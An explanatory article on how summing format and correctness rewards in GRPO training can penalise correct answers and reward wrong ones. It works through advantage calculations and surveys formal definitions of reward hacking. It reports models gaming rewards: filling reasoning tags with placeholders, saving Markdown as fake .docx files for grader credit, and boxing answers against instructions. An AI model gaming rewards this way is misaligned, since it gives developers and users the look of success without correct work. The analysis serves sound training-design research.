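# Reward hacking from misassigned credit when format and correctness are rewarded together

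## How rule-based rewards train a language model

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes responses, people or software score them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. The rewards are called rule-based or verifiable when the scores come from short programs with fixed criteria rather than from people or another neural network. This method suits problems whose answers a computer can check, especially mathematics and programming. Since early 2025, it has been a standard way to train models that reason at length before they answer.

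Often one program checks whether the answer is right and another checks whether the response has the required layout. Some developers add scores for length or language. Training needs a single number per response, so the developer has to combine the scores, and the result can misplace credit by penalizing a correct response for its layout or rewarding a wrong one for following the required layout. A model trained on misplaced credit may get better at earning the easy points while its answers get worse, which is one form of reward hacking.

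### From a prompt to an update

Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 6?" and the reference answer is 102. The model being trained is called the policy because, mathematically, it is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response. Sampling from it several times on this prompt yields different responses, which form a group. A program extracts the final answer from each response and assigns a correctness reward of 1 if it matches 102 and 0 otherwise.

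Other tasks need different scoring programs. *SRPO* (Kuaishou Kwaipilot Team, 2025) gave code 1 point if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. A program can also give partial credit. *Jigsaw-R1* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained image-reading models to reassemble shuffled pictures and scored a full solution by the fraction of pieces in the right place.

One reason to score responses with programs is that training produces so many. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a training run of 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 sampled responses per question, or about 5.3 million responses in total. DeepSeek trained neural networks to score responses to open-ended requests, but not for reasoning tasks, because its researchers had observed that neural reward models are open to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes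 a lot of computation.

A raw reward of 1 does not yet tell the training algorithm how strongly to reinforce a response. If every response to an easy question is correct, a correct one is nothing special. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024, handles this by comparing each response with the others in its group. It is a lighter relative of an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, which trains a second model alongside the policy to estimate how well a response should score. GRPO does without the second model and uses the group average as its yardstick. For a group of n responses with rewards r₁ to rₙ, the advantage of response i is

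Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

where m is the mean of the n rewards and s is their standard deviation. The DeepSeek formula does not specify which version of the standard deviation to use. All the worked numbers from here on use the sample version, which divides by n − 1:

s = √( Σ (rⱼ − m)² / (n − 1) )

Suppose the policy answers the multiplication question four times, with 102, 112, 92 and 107. If only correctness counts, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0.

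- The mean is 0.25.
- The deviations from the mean are 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. Their squares add up to 0.75.
- Dividing by 3 gives 0.25, and the square root gives s = 0.5.
- The advantages are 0.75 / 0.5 = 1.5 for the correct response and −0.25 / 0.5 = −0.5 for each wrong one.

(Dividing by n instead would give about 1.73 and −0.58. The choice stretches every advantage in the group by the same factor and never changes a sign.)

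The update then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lower that of responses with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. To keep each step small, a clipping rule limits how much the algorithm can gain from moving a response's probability far from its value at sampling time, and a penalty term discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek replaced this copy with the latest version of the policy every 400 steps. The cycle then repeats with new questions.

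In this basic form, the whole response gets one advantage, so the update raises or lowers the probability of the reasoning, the final answer and the tags around them together. The update does not depend on why the advantage was high or low.

If all the rewards in a group are equal, every deviation is zero and the group provides no training signal. This happens often. In the SRPO experiments, nearly half of the sampled groups had identical rewards, typically because the questions had become too easy. To address this, the team dropped questions that the model had answered correctly every time.

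### Why layout earns points

The program in the example has to find the answer before comparing it with 102. A response might mention 102 in passing among several intermediate results, or end with "so a bit over a hundred". Developers therefore specify where the final answer should go. DeepSeek asked for answers to math problems in a specified form, such as inside a box, so that a simple matching rule could check them reliably.

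DeepSeek's format reward had a different stated purpose, which was to make responses easier to interpret and analyze later. It encouraged the model to put its reasoning between a pair of "think" tags, separate from the answer. A DeepSeek response could therefore meet one requirement and fail the other, for example by giving a boxed answer that the checker could read but omitting a "think" tag. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) used one rule for both purposes. They required tags around both the reasoning and the answer, to help the scoring program parse the response and to help people interpret it.

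A model that uses tools also operates them through the layout of its output. The search agent in *CAS* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2026) writes its queries between "search" tags. When a query appears, generation halts, a search engine runs the query, and the retrieved documents go into the text between another pair of tags. If a tag is malformed, the software around the model may have no query to run.

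A format reward can also train the model to stop. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared two format rules on a model with 104 billion parameters. The loose rule required only tags around the reasoning. With this rule, responses rapidly grew longer while the reward stayed flat, and the researchers found endless garbled text after the answer. The strict rule required tags around both the reasoning and the answer, and the response had to end immediately after the last tag. This prevented the runaway length, and the team used the strict rule in all later training.

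DeepSeek's prompt spelled out the layout tags, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from a base model. A base model has learned to continue text and has not been trained on example conversations, so it may follow a layout instruction in the prompt only some of the time. Rewarding compliance is a direct way to make it more consistent.

### How accuracy plus format became a common recipe

DeepSeek's reward for R1-Zero was the sum of the accuracy reward and the format reward, weighted equally. The paper's introduction describes the reward as based only on the correctness of the final answer, but its section on reward design gives the sum. With this reward and no human-written reasoning to imitate, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The method was simple, and other groups began trying to reproduce the result within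 weeks.

R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese in its reasoning, so DeepSeek soon added a third reward when training its successor, R1. This language-consistency reward equals the share of words in the target language. It slightly reduced performance, which DeepSeek accepted in exchange for more readable reasoning. Rewards for format, language consistency and length are all auxiliary rewards, because they are added to the correctness reward and measure something else.

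Some replications of DeepSeek-R1 left out the format reward. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, tabulated the rewards used in 15 replications. Eight used accuracy plus format, five used accuracy alone, and two combined accuracy with length. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), one of those without a format reward, gave 1 for an exact match with the reference answer and 0 for everything else. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) also scored only correctness, across base models from several families. Later that year, *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) extended the method to open-ended tasks. It kept a format reward of 0 or 1, but for those tasks it replaced the answer checker with a trained reward model that scored answers from −5 to 5, a scale on which one format point weighs much less.

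The 2025 recipe, including its format score, was still in use in 2026, after the first wave of replications and at a much larger scale. Tang and colleagues trained a model with a trillion parameters on the sum of an accuracy score and a format score, each 0 or 1. As the problems got harder and correct answers could take many forms, they replaced the matching rule with a language model judge but kept the format check. Zhu and colleagues also scored both, with format at a lower weight. In *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), working with Alibaba's Qwen team, replaced the format reward with a deduction for incorrect formatting. Three reports are a small sample, and they don't show what the largest commercial developers do.

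### Four reward profiles and what each one receives

With two checks, each passed or failed, a response has one of four reward profiles, written (correctness, format). Suppose the arithmetic prompt asks for reasoning between "think" tags and an answer between "answer" tags:

- (1,1): the response gives 102, and all the tags are in order.
- (1,0): the response gives 102 between "answer" tags, but the closing "think" tag is missing.
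- (0,1): the tags are perfect and the answer is 112.
- (0,0): the answer is 112 and a tag is missing.

Aggregation turns the profile into the single reward r in the GRPO formula. Published rules differ more than the phrase "accuracy plus format" suggests. The table gives the reward for each profile, assuming that an answer is either right or wrong. The row with −1 illustrates a harsh format penalty and does not come from a particular paper.

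| Rule | Used by | (1,1) | (1,0) | (0,1) | (0,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, 1 for format | Tang and colleagues | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Plain sum, 0.5 for format | Wang and colleagues | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Plain sum, 0.2 for format | *SRPO* | 1.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Deduct 0.2 from correct answers in bad format, add 0.2 to wrong answers in good format | Zhu and colleagues | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 (or 0.1) |
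| Deduct 0.5 for bad format, whatever the answer | Mao and colleagues | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Count correctness only if the format passes, 0.1 for format | Sarangi and Salam | 1.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| −1 for bad format, otherwise correctness | schematic | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Correctness alone | *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, *SimpleRL-Zoo* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Some rows of the table leave out details. *SRPO* also subtracts 0.1 for mixing languages and gives 0.2 for a partly correct answer, such as only one of several right options. Zhu and colleagues give the 0.1 to a wrong response that breaks the format but still produces an answer section. The table follows Tang and colleagues' formula, which is a simple sum, but they also state that only properly terminated responses receive any credit. Taken literally, that rule would give some (1,0) responses a reward of 0 rather than 1.

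The (1,0) entry for correctness alone depends on which part of the format is wrong, because a checker may need some of the formatting to find the answer. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* extracts the answer from between "answer" tags, so a correct response with broken reasoning tags receives 1, but one with no answer tags receives 0.

Mao and colleagues explain their deduction with an example. Their model sometimes closed its reasoning section more than once and wrote the same correct summary after each closing tag. They thought it wrong to treat such a response as fully correct, since the format was broken, or as a failure, so it keeps half a point. These cases made up a tiny fraction of responses, and the exact size of the deduction hardly affected their results.

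Some of the rules are more alike than they look. GRPO subtracts the group mean, so adding the same constant to every reward changes no advantage. Subtracting 0.5 from each number in the row for Wang and colleagues gives the row for Mao and colleagues, so a bonus of 0.5 for good format is equivalent to a deduction of 0.5 for bad format. The formula in Zhu and colleagues has a penalty for one case and a bonus for another, but apart from the 0.1 it equals 0.8 times correctness plus 0.2 times format.

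Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number changes nothing either, because the standard deviation changes by the same factor. The weighted sums therefore differ only in the weight they give correctness relative to format. That ratio is 1 to 1 for Tang and colleagues, 2 to 1 for Wang and colleagues and Mao and colleagues, 4 to 1 for Zhu and colleagues, and 5 to 1 for *SRPO*.

Sarangi and Salam's rule and the schematic −1 penalty have no such ratio, because the value of good format depends on whether the answer is correct. Under Sarangi and Salam's rule, fixing the tags adds 1.1 points to a correct response and 0.1 to a wrong one. Under the −1 penalty, it adds 2 points to a correct response and 1 to a wrong one. These are also the two rows in which (0,1) scores higher than (1,0).

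## How a correct response comes to be penalised

Depending on the rule, a correct answer in a bad layout can earn anything from full marks to a score well below zero. Losing a few points may be just what the developer intended. The trouble starts when the loss makes training discourage the correct answer itself, or when good layout makes training encourage a wrong one. Misaligned attribution is credit or blame that does not match a response's true value because another reward got mixed in. It produces two errors:

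- Under-crediting penalizes a correct response for its format.
- Over-crediting rewards a wrong response for its format or another auxiliary quality, such as being short.

The sign of the advantage is the clearest test of whether credit has been misassigned, because it determines whether a response becomes more or less likely. Credit can also be misassigned without changing the sign. For example, a wrong response with perfect tags may still get a negative advantage, but one closer to zero than it would have received for its wrong answer alone.

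A response's true value depends on what the developer wants. If a malformed tag stops a search agent's query from running, the response is worse, and a penalty is fair. A heavy penalty for a missing tag around the reasoning is harder to justify when the answer is right and easy to find. The examples below assume the developer cares much more about the answer than about the tags.

### Rules that rank a wrong answer higher

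The error can already be in the scoring rule. Under the rule that Sarangi and Salam used, correctness counts only if the format passes. A response that correctly answers 102 to "What is 17 × 6?" but is missing a "think" tag therefore scores 0, while one that answers 112 with perfect tags scores 0.1. If the other two responses in the group fail both checks, the rewards are 0, 0.1, 0 and 0. GRPO would then give the wrong answer with perfect tags an advantage of +1.5 and the correct answer −0.5, the same as the two complete failures.

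Sarangi and Salam, however, used REINFORCE++, which, unlike GRPO, compares each response with the whole training batch rather than its own group. If many other responses in the batch earn the full 1.1, then 0 and 0.1 are both below average, and both responses become less likely, though the wrong one is penalised slightly less.

Under other scoring rules, a correct response can score even further below a wrong one. *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. A response received 1 point for good format or −1 for bad format. It received a further 2 points if the answer was right, −1.5 if it was wrong, and −2 if the scoring program found no answer it could parse. A wrong answer in good format therefore scored −0.5, while a correct answer in a layout the program could not parse scored −3.

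Xie and colleagues tightened their format check because, under their earlier, looser rules, the model skipped the reasoning, guessed repeatedly, or filled the reasoning section with phrases like "thinking process here". But their list of exploits also includes correct answers that the program could not extract because of how they were arranged, which seems more like a formatting mistake than a trick. The stricter check gives the same −1 to a guess with no reasoning and to sound reasoning with a repeated tag, so it reduces over-crediting but increases under-crediting.

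*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026), a study of whether it helps to train on easy problems before hard ones, uses similar scores. One of its reward functions gives a total of −2 to any response in the wrong format, even if the answer is correct. The scores for a wrong answer in the right format add up to −0.5 or −1. The study did not enforce the format during evaluation, so a response counted as correct there could have earned −2 in training.

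*SimpleRL-Zoo*, whose main experiments scored only correctness, also tested a reward of −1 for any response in the wrong format. A correct answer in the wrong format therefore scored lower than a wrong answer in the right format, which received 0. The researchers point out that many base models follow the format poorly at first, so the penalty falls on many correct attempts.

Adding the format and correctness scores ranks a correct answer in bad format above a wrong answer in good format as long as format carries less weight than correctness, as it did for Zhu and colleagues. At equal weights, as in *DeepSeek-R1*, the two answers tie. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, call a rule symmetric if swapping the scores leaves the total unchanged. Every symmetric rule gives these two answers equal credit.

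### Answers that the checker never finds

So far the correctness score has been accurate, except in the *Logic-RL* case. But a program can only check an answer it has extracted. Wang and colleagues extracted answers from between "answer" tags, and their format reward also required those tags. A response that solves the puzzle but leaves out the tags therefore loses both rewards. Its true profile is (1,0), but the program records (0,0).

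If the grader reads answers only from inside the tags, an equal-weight sum of format and correctness rewards scores a wrong answer in tags above a correct answer without them. The two would otherwise tie. Suppose one response says in an ordinary sentence that 17 × 6 is 102, while three others put wrong answers between perfect tags. The rewards are 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the correct response gets an advantage of −1.5 and each wrong one gets +0.5.

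If the reward measured only correctness, all four rewards would be 0 and the group would have no effect on training. This would keep the policy from learning to prefer the wrong answers, but it would also learn nothing from the correct one. Changing the reward weights cannot recover the lost credit, because the correctness score is already wrong before the program combines the scores.

A more forgiving program would find more answers. The one in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* looks for a closing "answer" tag, then for the words "Final answer:", then for a closing "think" tag. If it finds none of these, it treats the whole response as the answer. This helps in the evaluation, but in training the separate format check still sets the reward to −2, whether or not the program finds the answer.

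The way an answer is written can also affect its reward after extraction. For one set of math problems in the same study, an answer such as 102.0 earned the correctness reward but missed an additional reward for whole numbers.

### Three groups worked by hand

Suppose the program extracts every answer correctly and adds the two scores with equal weight. GRPO can still penalise a correct response, because its advantage depends on the rest of the group. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) report in *GDPO* that developers generally add up each response's rewards and then apply GRPO to the totals. The table applies this method to three groups of four responses.

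| Group | Profiles | Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | (1,0), (1,1), (1,1), (0,1) | 1, 2, 2, 1 | 1.5 | 0.58 | −0.87, +0.87, +0.87, −0.87 |
| All correct | (1,0), (1,1), (1,1), (1,1) | 1, 2, 2, 2 | 1.75 | 0.5 | −1.5, +0.5, +0.5, +0.5 |
| All wrong | (0,1), (0,0), (0,0), (0,0) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | +1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 |

For the mixed group, the arithmetic goes like this:

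- The deviations from the mean are −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5.
- Their squares add up to 1. Dividing by 3 gives 0.33, and the square root is 0.58.
- Each advantage is therefore 0.5 / 0.58 = 0.87 in size, negative for the two responses with a reward of 1.

The correct but badly formatted response and the wrong response both get an advantage of −0.87. If only correctness counted, the four rewards would be 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the badly formatted response would get +0.5 and the wrong one −1.5. Adding the format reward therefore penalises a correct response that would otherwise have been reinforced, and it cuts the penalty for the wrong one by about two-fifths.

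No later step in the calculation can separate these two responses. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *BalCapRLa* for image captions scored on several qualities. If the rest of the group is fixed, a response's advantage depends only on its total score.

In the all-correct group, correctness alone would give every response an advantage of zero, so the differences in advantage come entirely from format. The badly formatted response gets −1.5, as large a penalty as a wrong answer would get among three correct ones. Ranking it last is reasonable, since a correct answer in good format is better than one in bad format, but training makes this response less likely even though its math is correct.

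The all-wrong group shows the opposite error. The response with perfect tags and the wrong answer 112 gets +1.5, the same as the only correct answer received when correctness was the sole reward.

A plain sum of the two rewards can also erase the training signal. If a group has one correct response in bad format and three wrong ones in good format, every total is 1 and every advantage is zero, even though the group contains the contrast between right and wrong that training needs. Liu and colleagues describe the same loss in a group of three, where two responses earn only one of the rewards and the third earns only the other.

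### Why the format weight cancels out

Giving format a smaller weight looks like an obvious remedy. In the all-correct and all-wrong groups, it changes nothing. Let c be the correctness score that every response in the group shares, fᵢ the format score of response i, and w the format weight, which can be any positive number. Then:

- The reward is rᵢ = c + w·fᵢ.
- The group mean is m = c + w·f̄, where f̄ is the mean format score.
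- The deviation is rᵢ − m = w·(fᵢ − f̄), so c drops out.
- The standard deviation of the rewards is s = w·s_f, where s_f is the standard deviation of the format scores.

Dividing the deviation by s removes w:

Aᵢ = w·(fᵢ − f̄) / (w·s_f) = (fᵢ − f̄) / s_f

In the all-correct group, a format weight of 0.2 gives rewards of 1, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.2. The mean is 1.15 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the badly formatted response again gets an advantage of −0.15 / 0.1 = −1.5. A weight of 0.001 gives the same advantage, but a weight of exactly zero makes it zero.

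The penalty for a single exception grows with the size of the group. If one response out of n gets a different reward from the rest, which all get the same one, its advantage is (n − 1)/√n in size, the largest value the formula allows. That is 1.5 for a group of four and 3.75 for a group of 16, the number of responses DeepSeek sampled per question. So as formatting mistakes get rarer, each one can receive a larger penalty.

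Liu and colleagues found the same loss of scale by listing every outcome for two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards. Whether the responses' total rewards are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2, their advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. They argue that earning both rewards should count for more than earning one. The concern here is that a difference in format alone can have as much influence as a difference in both format and correctness.

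*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) derives the cancellation for length penalties using two wrong responses, one slightly shorter and therefore given a slightly higher reward. The steepness of the penalty cancels out of the advantage, so a gentle penalty produces the same advantages as a severe one. The proof also concludes that the advantage grows without limit as the two lengths get closer. That cannot be right, because in a group of two the advantages are always ±0.71 if the rewards differ at all.

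The cancellation is not quite exact in real training code. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, add a small constant to the standard deviation to prevent division by zero. If that constant were 0.0001, a format weight of 0.01 would give an advantage of −1.47 instead of −1.5. Some variants of GRPO skip the division. The badly formatted response in the all-correct group then gets −0.75w, so a smaller weight reduces the penalty but does not remove it.

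In mixed groups, the weight does matter. With correctness worth 1 point, a correct response in bad format scores 1, and the group mean is the share of correct responses plus w times the share of well-formatted ones. The response is therefore below the mean when

w × (share in good format) > (share of wrong answers)

In the mixed group from the table, three-quarters of the responses are well formatted and one-quarter are wrong. At w = 1, the left side is 0.75 and the response gets a penalty. Zhu and colleagues' ratio of 4 to 1 corresponds to w = 0.25, which lowers the left side to about 0.19 and makes the advantage slightly positive, at +0.13.

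This protection weakens as training succeeds. Wrong answers become rarer and good format more common, so more groups contain only correct answers. In those groups, any positive format weight penalises a correct response with bad format. This is one reason small weights have been an unreliable fix.

Other auxiliary rewards cause the same problem, even when every correct response outscores every wrong one. *DRPO* (2025) gives an example with six responses, three of them correct. A length penalty reduces the rewards of the correct ones from 1 each to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2, and the wrong ones stay at 0. The longest correct response still scores higher than any wrong answer, but its 0.2 is below the group mean of 0.255. Its advantage drops from 1 to −0.17. (The paper seems to switch between two versions of the standard deviation. Dividing by n − 1 throughout, the drop is from 0.91 to −0.17.)

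### A proof, and a gap in it

Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GDEPO*, set out to prove in general that correct responses can get negative advantages. They work on automated theorem proving, in which a model writes formal proofs and a program called Lean checks them. In their setup, a response's total reward is α times its correctness, which is 0 or 1, plus a weighted average of auxiliary scores between 0 and 1. They make three assumptions:

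- Correctness is statistically independent of the auxiliary scores.
- The group contains both correct and wrong responses, the expected auxiliary scores are strictly between 0 and 1, and the totals are not all equal.
- Every weight is positive.

The next part of the proof, which is sound, compares the average total of the correct responses with the average of the whole group. If the correct responses have the lower average, at least one of them must have a total below the group mean. That response has a negative advantage, because the sign of an advantage depends only on whether the total is above or below the group mean.

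Yan and colleagues also argue the converse, that a correct response can have a negative advantage only if the correct responses average less than the group. The mixed group is a counterexample. Its correct responses have totals of 1, 2 and 2, which average 1.67, above the group mean of 1.5, but the response with a total of 1 still has an advantage of −0.87. The argument rules out only the possibility that every correct response is at or above the mean. One can be below it while the others pull the average up.

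Judging the problem by the average correct response makes it look much rarer than it is. Correct responses average less than the group only if the wrong ones' auxiliary scores exceed theirs by more than α on average. This is impossible when α is 1, as in an equal-weight sum, because auxiliary scores range from 0 to 1. Assuming that correctness and auxiliary scores are independent makes the condition harder to meet at any α, since correct and wrong responses then have the same auxiliary scores on average. But a single correct response can get a negative advantage if it is badly formatted and most of the group is correct, even if the wrong responses don't have higher auxiliary scores overall.

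Yan and colleagues also tested a combined reward. When they rewarded only correctness, their model proved 84.8% of the theorems in MiniF2F, a set of competition problems. Adding rewards for brevity and for avoiding repetition, still with ordinary GRPO, lowered this to 83.2%, averaged over ten runs, and shortened the output by about 18%. Negative advantages on correct proofs would be expected to cause such a drop, but other effects of rewarding brevity could also explain it.

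### One number for every token

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and GRPO applies a response's single advantage to all of them. The −1.5 for a missing closing tag in the all-correct group therefore also applies to "17 × 6 = 102", and the +1.5 for good format in the all-wrong group to "17 × 6 = 112".

In *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*, Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026) call the result "misattributed credit". Their model solves a math problem and then states how confident it is in the answer. If the whole response shares one advantage, a badly judged confidence figure can make a good solution less likely. Zhai and colleagues describe a model that fills in every argument of a tool call correctly but omits the "think" tag. The format penalty falls equally on the correct arguments.

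Rewards for other parts of an output can also be credited to the wrong tokens. In *SLCA-GRPO* (2026), a model calls tools and then writes a summary, and rewards for the summary also affect the tool-call tokens. The model in *Zoom-Zero* (2025) answers questions about videos and locates the relevant moment. Summing its rewards and giving every token the same advantage hides which part earned which reward.

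Zhai and colleagues tried to measure how much of a response each reward depends on. They ran finished responses through the model with and without the information that a scoring program uses, such as the required format or a reference answer, and recorded how much the model's prediction for each token changed. For a given reward, 80% of the change fell on 13% to 15% of the tokens in tool-calling tasks and on 26% to 29% in database queries.

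The researchers checked this indirect measure on tasks where they knew which part of the response a program reads. For requirements that the response met, that part made up about a tenth of the text and received roughly 30% of the change. The measure therefore gives more weight to the right tokens but doesn't isolate them. It still suggests that most of a typical response has little to do with any one reward.

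The harm to sound reasoning is limited because the advantages in a group add up to zero. If all four responses in the all-correct group begin with the same steps, the three +0.5 advantages roughly cancel the −1.5 on those steps. The remaining penalty falls on whatever the badly formatted response does differently. Suppose the other three calculate 17 × 6 by splitting 17 into 10 and 7, while this one calculates 20 × 6 − 3 × 6. The other responses don't offset the penalty on that method, so both the method and the missing tag become less likely.

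Such accidents tend to average out over many groups if formatting mistakes are unrelated to the method, because the unusual method will sometimes be well formatted and gain from comparison with a familiar one that has a broken tag. The errors do not average out when a method tends to come with a particular layout. Xie and colleagues ran into this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics. It had a strong tendency to write blocks of Python code, which often broke their format rules, and even penalizing some of the markup did not fully suppress this. A format penalty on such a response also discourages solving the problem with code, whether or not the code is correct.

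## When misassigned credit counts as reward hacking

Misassigned credit is a fault in the training setup that exists before the policy has learned anything from it. It may lead to reward hacking, in which training raises the policy's score but lowers the true reward, meaning what the developer wants from a response. Suppose a correct answer to "What is 17 × 6?" gets an advantage of −1.5 because of a missing tag. If the model then learns to close its tags and solves as many problems as before, the penalty was unfair but did no lasting harm. It is reward hacking if the model instead drops a calculation method that often came with broken tags and solves fewer problems as a result.

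### Rewards that disagree about which policy is better

The first formal definition comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Take two reward functions, R₁ and R₂. Let J₁(π) be the average reward that a policy π earns under R₁, and J₂(π) its average under R₂. The two rewards are hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

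J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

π′ scores higher than π under R₁ but lower under R₂. If R₁ is the training reward (the proxy) and R₂ is the true reward, moving from π to π′ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable. Raising the proxy reward may then leave the true reward unchanged, but it can never lower it.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans a house with three equally important rooms. Rewarding it for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe in this sense, even though it gets no reward for the kitchen. Rewarding it only for the attic is unsafe, because cleaning the attic alone then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

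Format rewards create the same kind of disagreement between the proxy and the true reward. In this invented example, the true reward is correctness alone, while the proxy gives 1 point for a correct answer and 1 for good format.

| Policy | Correct | Well formatted | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 50% | 1.1 |
| Tidier, less accurate | 50% | 100% | 1.5 |
| Tidier, equally accurate | 60% | 100% | 1.6 |

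The policies in the first two rows make the pair of rewards hackable. But the third policy scores higher than the second and loses no accuracy, so training might never end up at the second. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

Hackability is also very hard to avoid. They prove that if the set includes every policy that picks its actions according to probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them scores every policy the same. A language model is such a policy, so adding even a tiny format reward to correctness makes the total hackable with respect to correctness alone. A developer therefore can't tell much about how serious the problem is just from knowing that a reward is hackable.

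The weight on format limits how much hacking that raises the average total reward can lower accuracy. Let format have weight w and correctness weight 1. Moving from one policy to another changes the average total by the change in the share of correct answers plus w times the change in the share of well-formatted ones. The share of well-formatted answers can rise by at most 1, so if the total went up, any fall in the share of correct answers must be smaller than w. With a format weight of 0.2, such hacking lowers accuracy by less than 20 percentage points.

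GRPO does not simply maximise the average total reward, because dividing by the group's standard deviation can cancel a reward's weight. Li and colleagues trained a small model with weight 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on a deliberately silly auxiliary reward for answering with a negative number. The model ended up giving negative answers almost every time, and its correctness score was at most 0.03, compared with 0.31 for a model trained on correctness alone. Its weighted total works out at about 0.13, while the correctness-only model, which gave negative answers about 4% of the time, would score about 0.28. The training reward therefore ranks the two models as the developer would, so the failure in this comparison lies in how GRPO optimised the reward.

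### Hacking a combination of accurate scores

Li and colleagues adapt the definition to rewards with several parts. Let J_f(π) be a policy's average reward after aggregation, and J*(π) its average true reward. The aggregate shows multi-reward hacking if, for every policy π_f that maximises J_f, there is some other policy π with

J_f(π_f) > J_f(π) and J*(π_f) < J*(π)

So the policy with the highest aggregate score is actually worse than some policy with a lower one. This condition is stricter than hackability because it must involve the best-scoring policy, whereas hackability can involve any two. It can hold even if each separate score is perfectly accurate, because it depends on how the scores are combined.

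Applied literally to correctness plus format, this definition finds no hacking at all. A policy that always gives the right answer in perfect format gets the highest possible total, and nothing beats it on correctness. But a real model can't simply decide to be right. Li and colleagues build this limit into a simplified model with two useful kinds of response:

- The safe response always earns the auxiliary reward, and is correct with probability η.
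- The serious attempt earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise it earns correctness alone with probability ρ, and nothing if it fails.

If η and ρ are both below 1, an equal-weight sum gives the safe response the higher average, and Li and colleagues prove that an idealised version of GRPO converges to it. Whether this is hacking depends on the true reward. If only correctness matters, it is hacking whenever ρ is above zero. If a correct answer is truly worth w_P and the auxiliary quality is worth a smaller amount w_A, it is hacking only when

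ρ × w_P > w_A

With true values of 0.9 and 0.1, ρ has to exceed 1/9. On problems harder than that, the safe response is better by the developer's own values, so a policy that gives up on them isn't reward hacking.

In the model, a serious attempt often forfeits the auxiliary reward. This is plausible for brevity, because working through a problem takes words, but less plausible for format, because closing a tag barely interferes with solving the problem. Li and colleagues tested brevity, negative answers and program speed, but not format.

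Researchers often use "reward hacking" more loosely. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) describes a medical search agent whose training reward added a format score whether or not the answer was correct. The format score rose steadily while the correctness score fluctuated with no clear upward trend, which the paper calls "a classic manifestation of reward hacking". Under either formal definition, a flat true reward isn't enough to count as reward hacking. When the team counted format only for correct answers, both scores improved. If the format score ended up about as high as before, the original sum would also have ranked this second policy higher. In that case, training had failed to find the better policy, which is still a good reason to change the reward but is a different fault from a reward that ranks bad policies above good ones.

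### Does format have value of its own?

Li and colleagues' condition can't be applied without a value for w_A, and for format that value varies a lot between tasks.

A search agent can't work if its tool calls fail to parse, so good format is part of its job. But format doesn't necessarily need a separate reward. An agent that can't search will get more answers wrong, so the correctness reward already discourages malformed queries, though slowly and indirectly.

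The case for a separate check is stronger when the answer grader can't see the failure. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) trained agents to produce files such as spreadsheets and Word documents. An agent could write plain Markdown text, save it with a .docx extension, and still collect partial credit from a grader that read only the text. The researchers gave missing or invalid files a reward of zero. A user who asked for a Word document and got a broken file would probably agree with them. (They describe the check as preventing reward hacking, but in the run without it the training reward collapsed after step 40. Hacking in the formal sense would have raised it.)

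A math answer missing its box is different. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the box is there for the checking program, and a person reading "so the answer is 102" loses nothing without it. *RLAR* (2026), a paper on reward systems for training across several tasks, reports how far a score can then differ from ability. The prompts for GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, required four hash marks before the answer, while those for a second math benchmark required a box. Models trained with three of the comparison reward systems boxed all their answers and scored 0.00 on GSM8K, though they could very likely solve at least some of the problems. The paper calls this format hacking, and the models did ignore an explicit instruction. Some users would mind that, and it would matter a great deal if another program had to read the number after the hash marks.

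A correct response with duplicate thinking tags falls between these cases, and Mao and colleagues give it half credit. Some penalty is reasonable, because software that separates the reasoning from the answer may show the user a stray tag and the same paragraph twice, and a developer has reason to discourage duplicate tags before they become more common. But half credit seems a large penalty for a repeated paragraph when the user still gets the right answer.

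Against this view, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, treats format purely as a means. It describes a model that earned points for format while getting the problems wrong, and concludes that a wrong answer should score about equally badly in any format, so that format matters only once the answer is correct.

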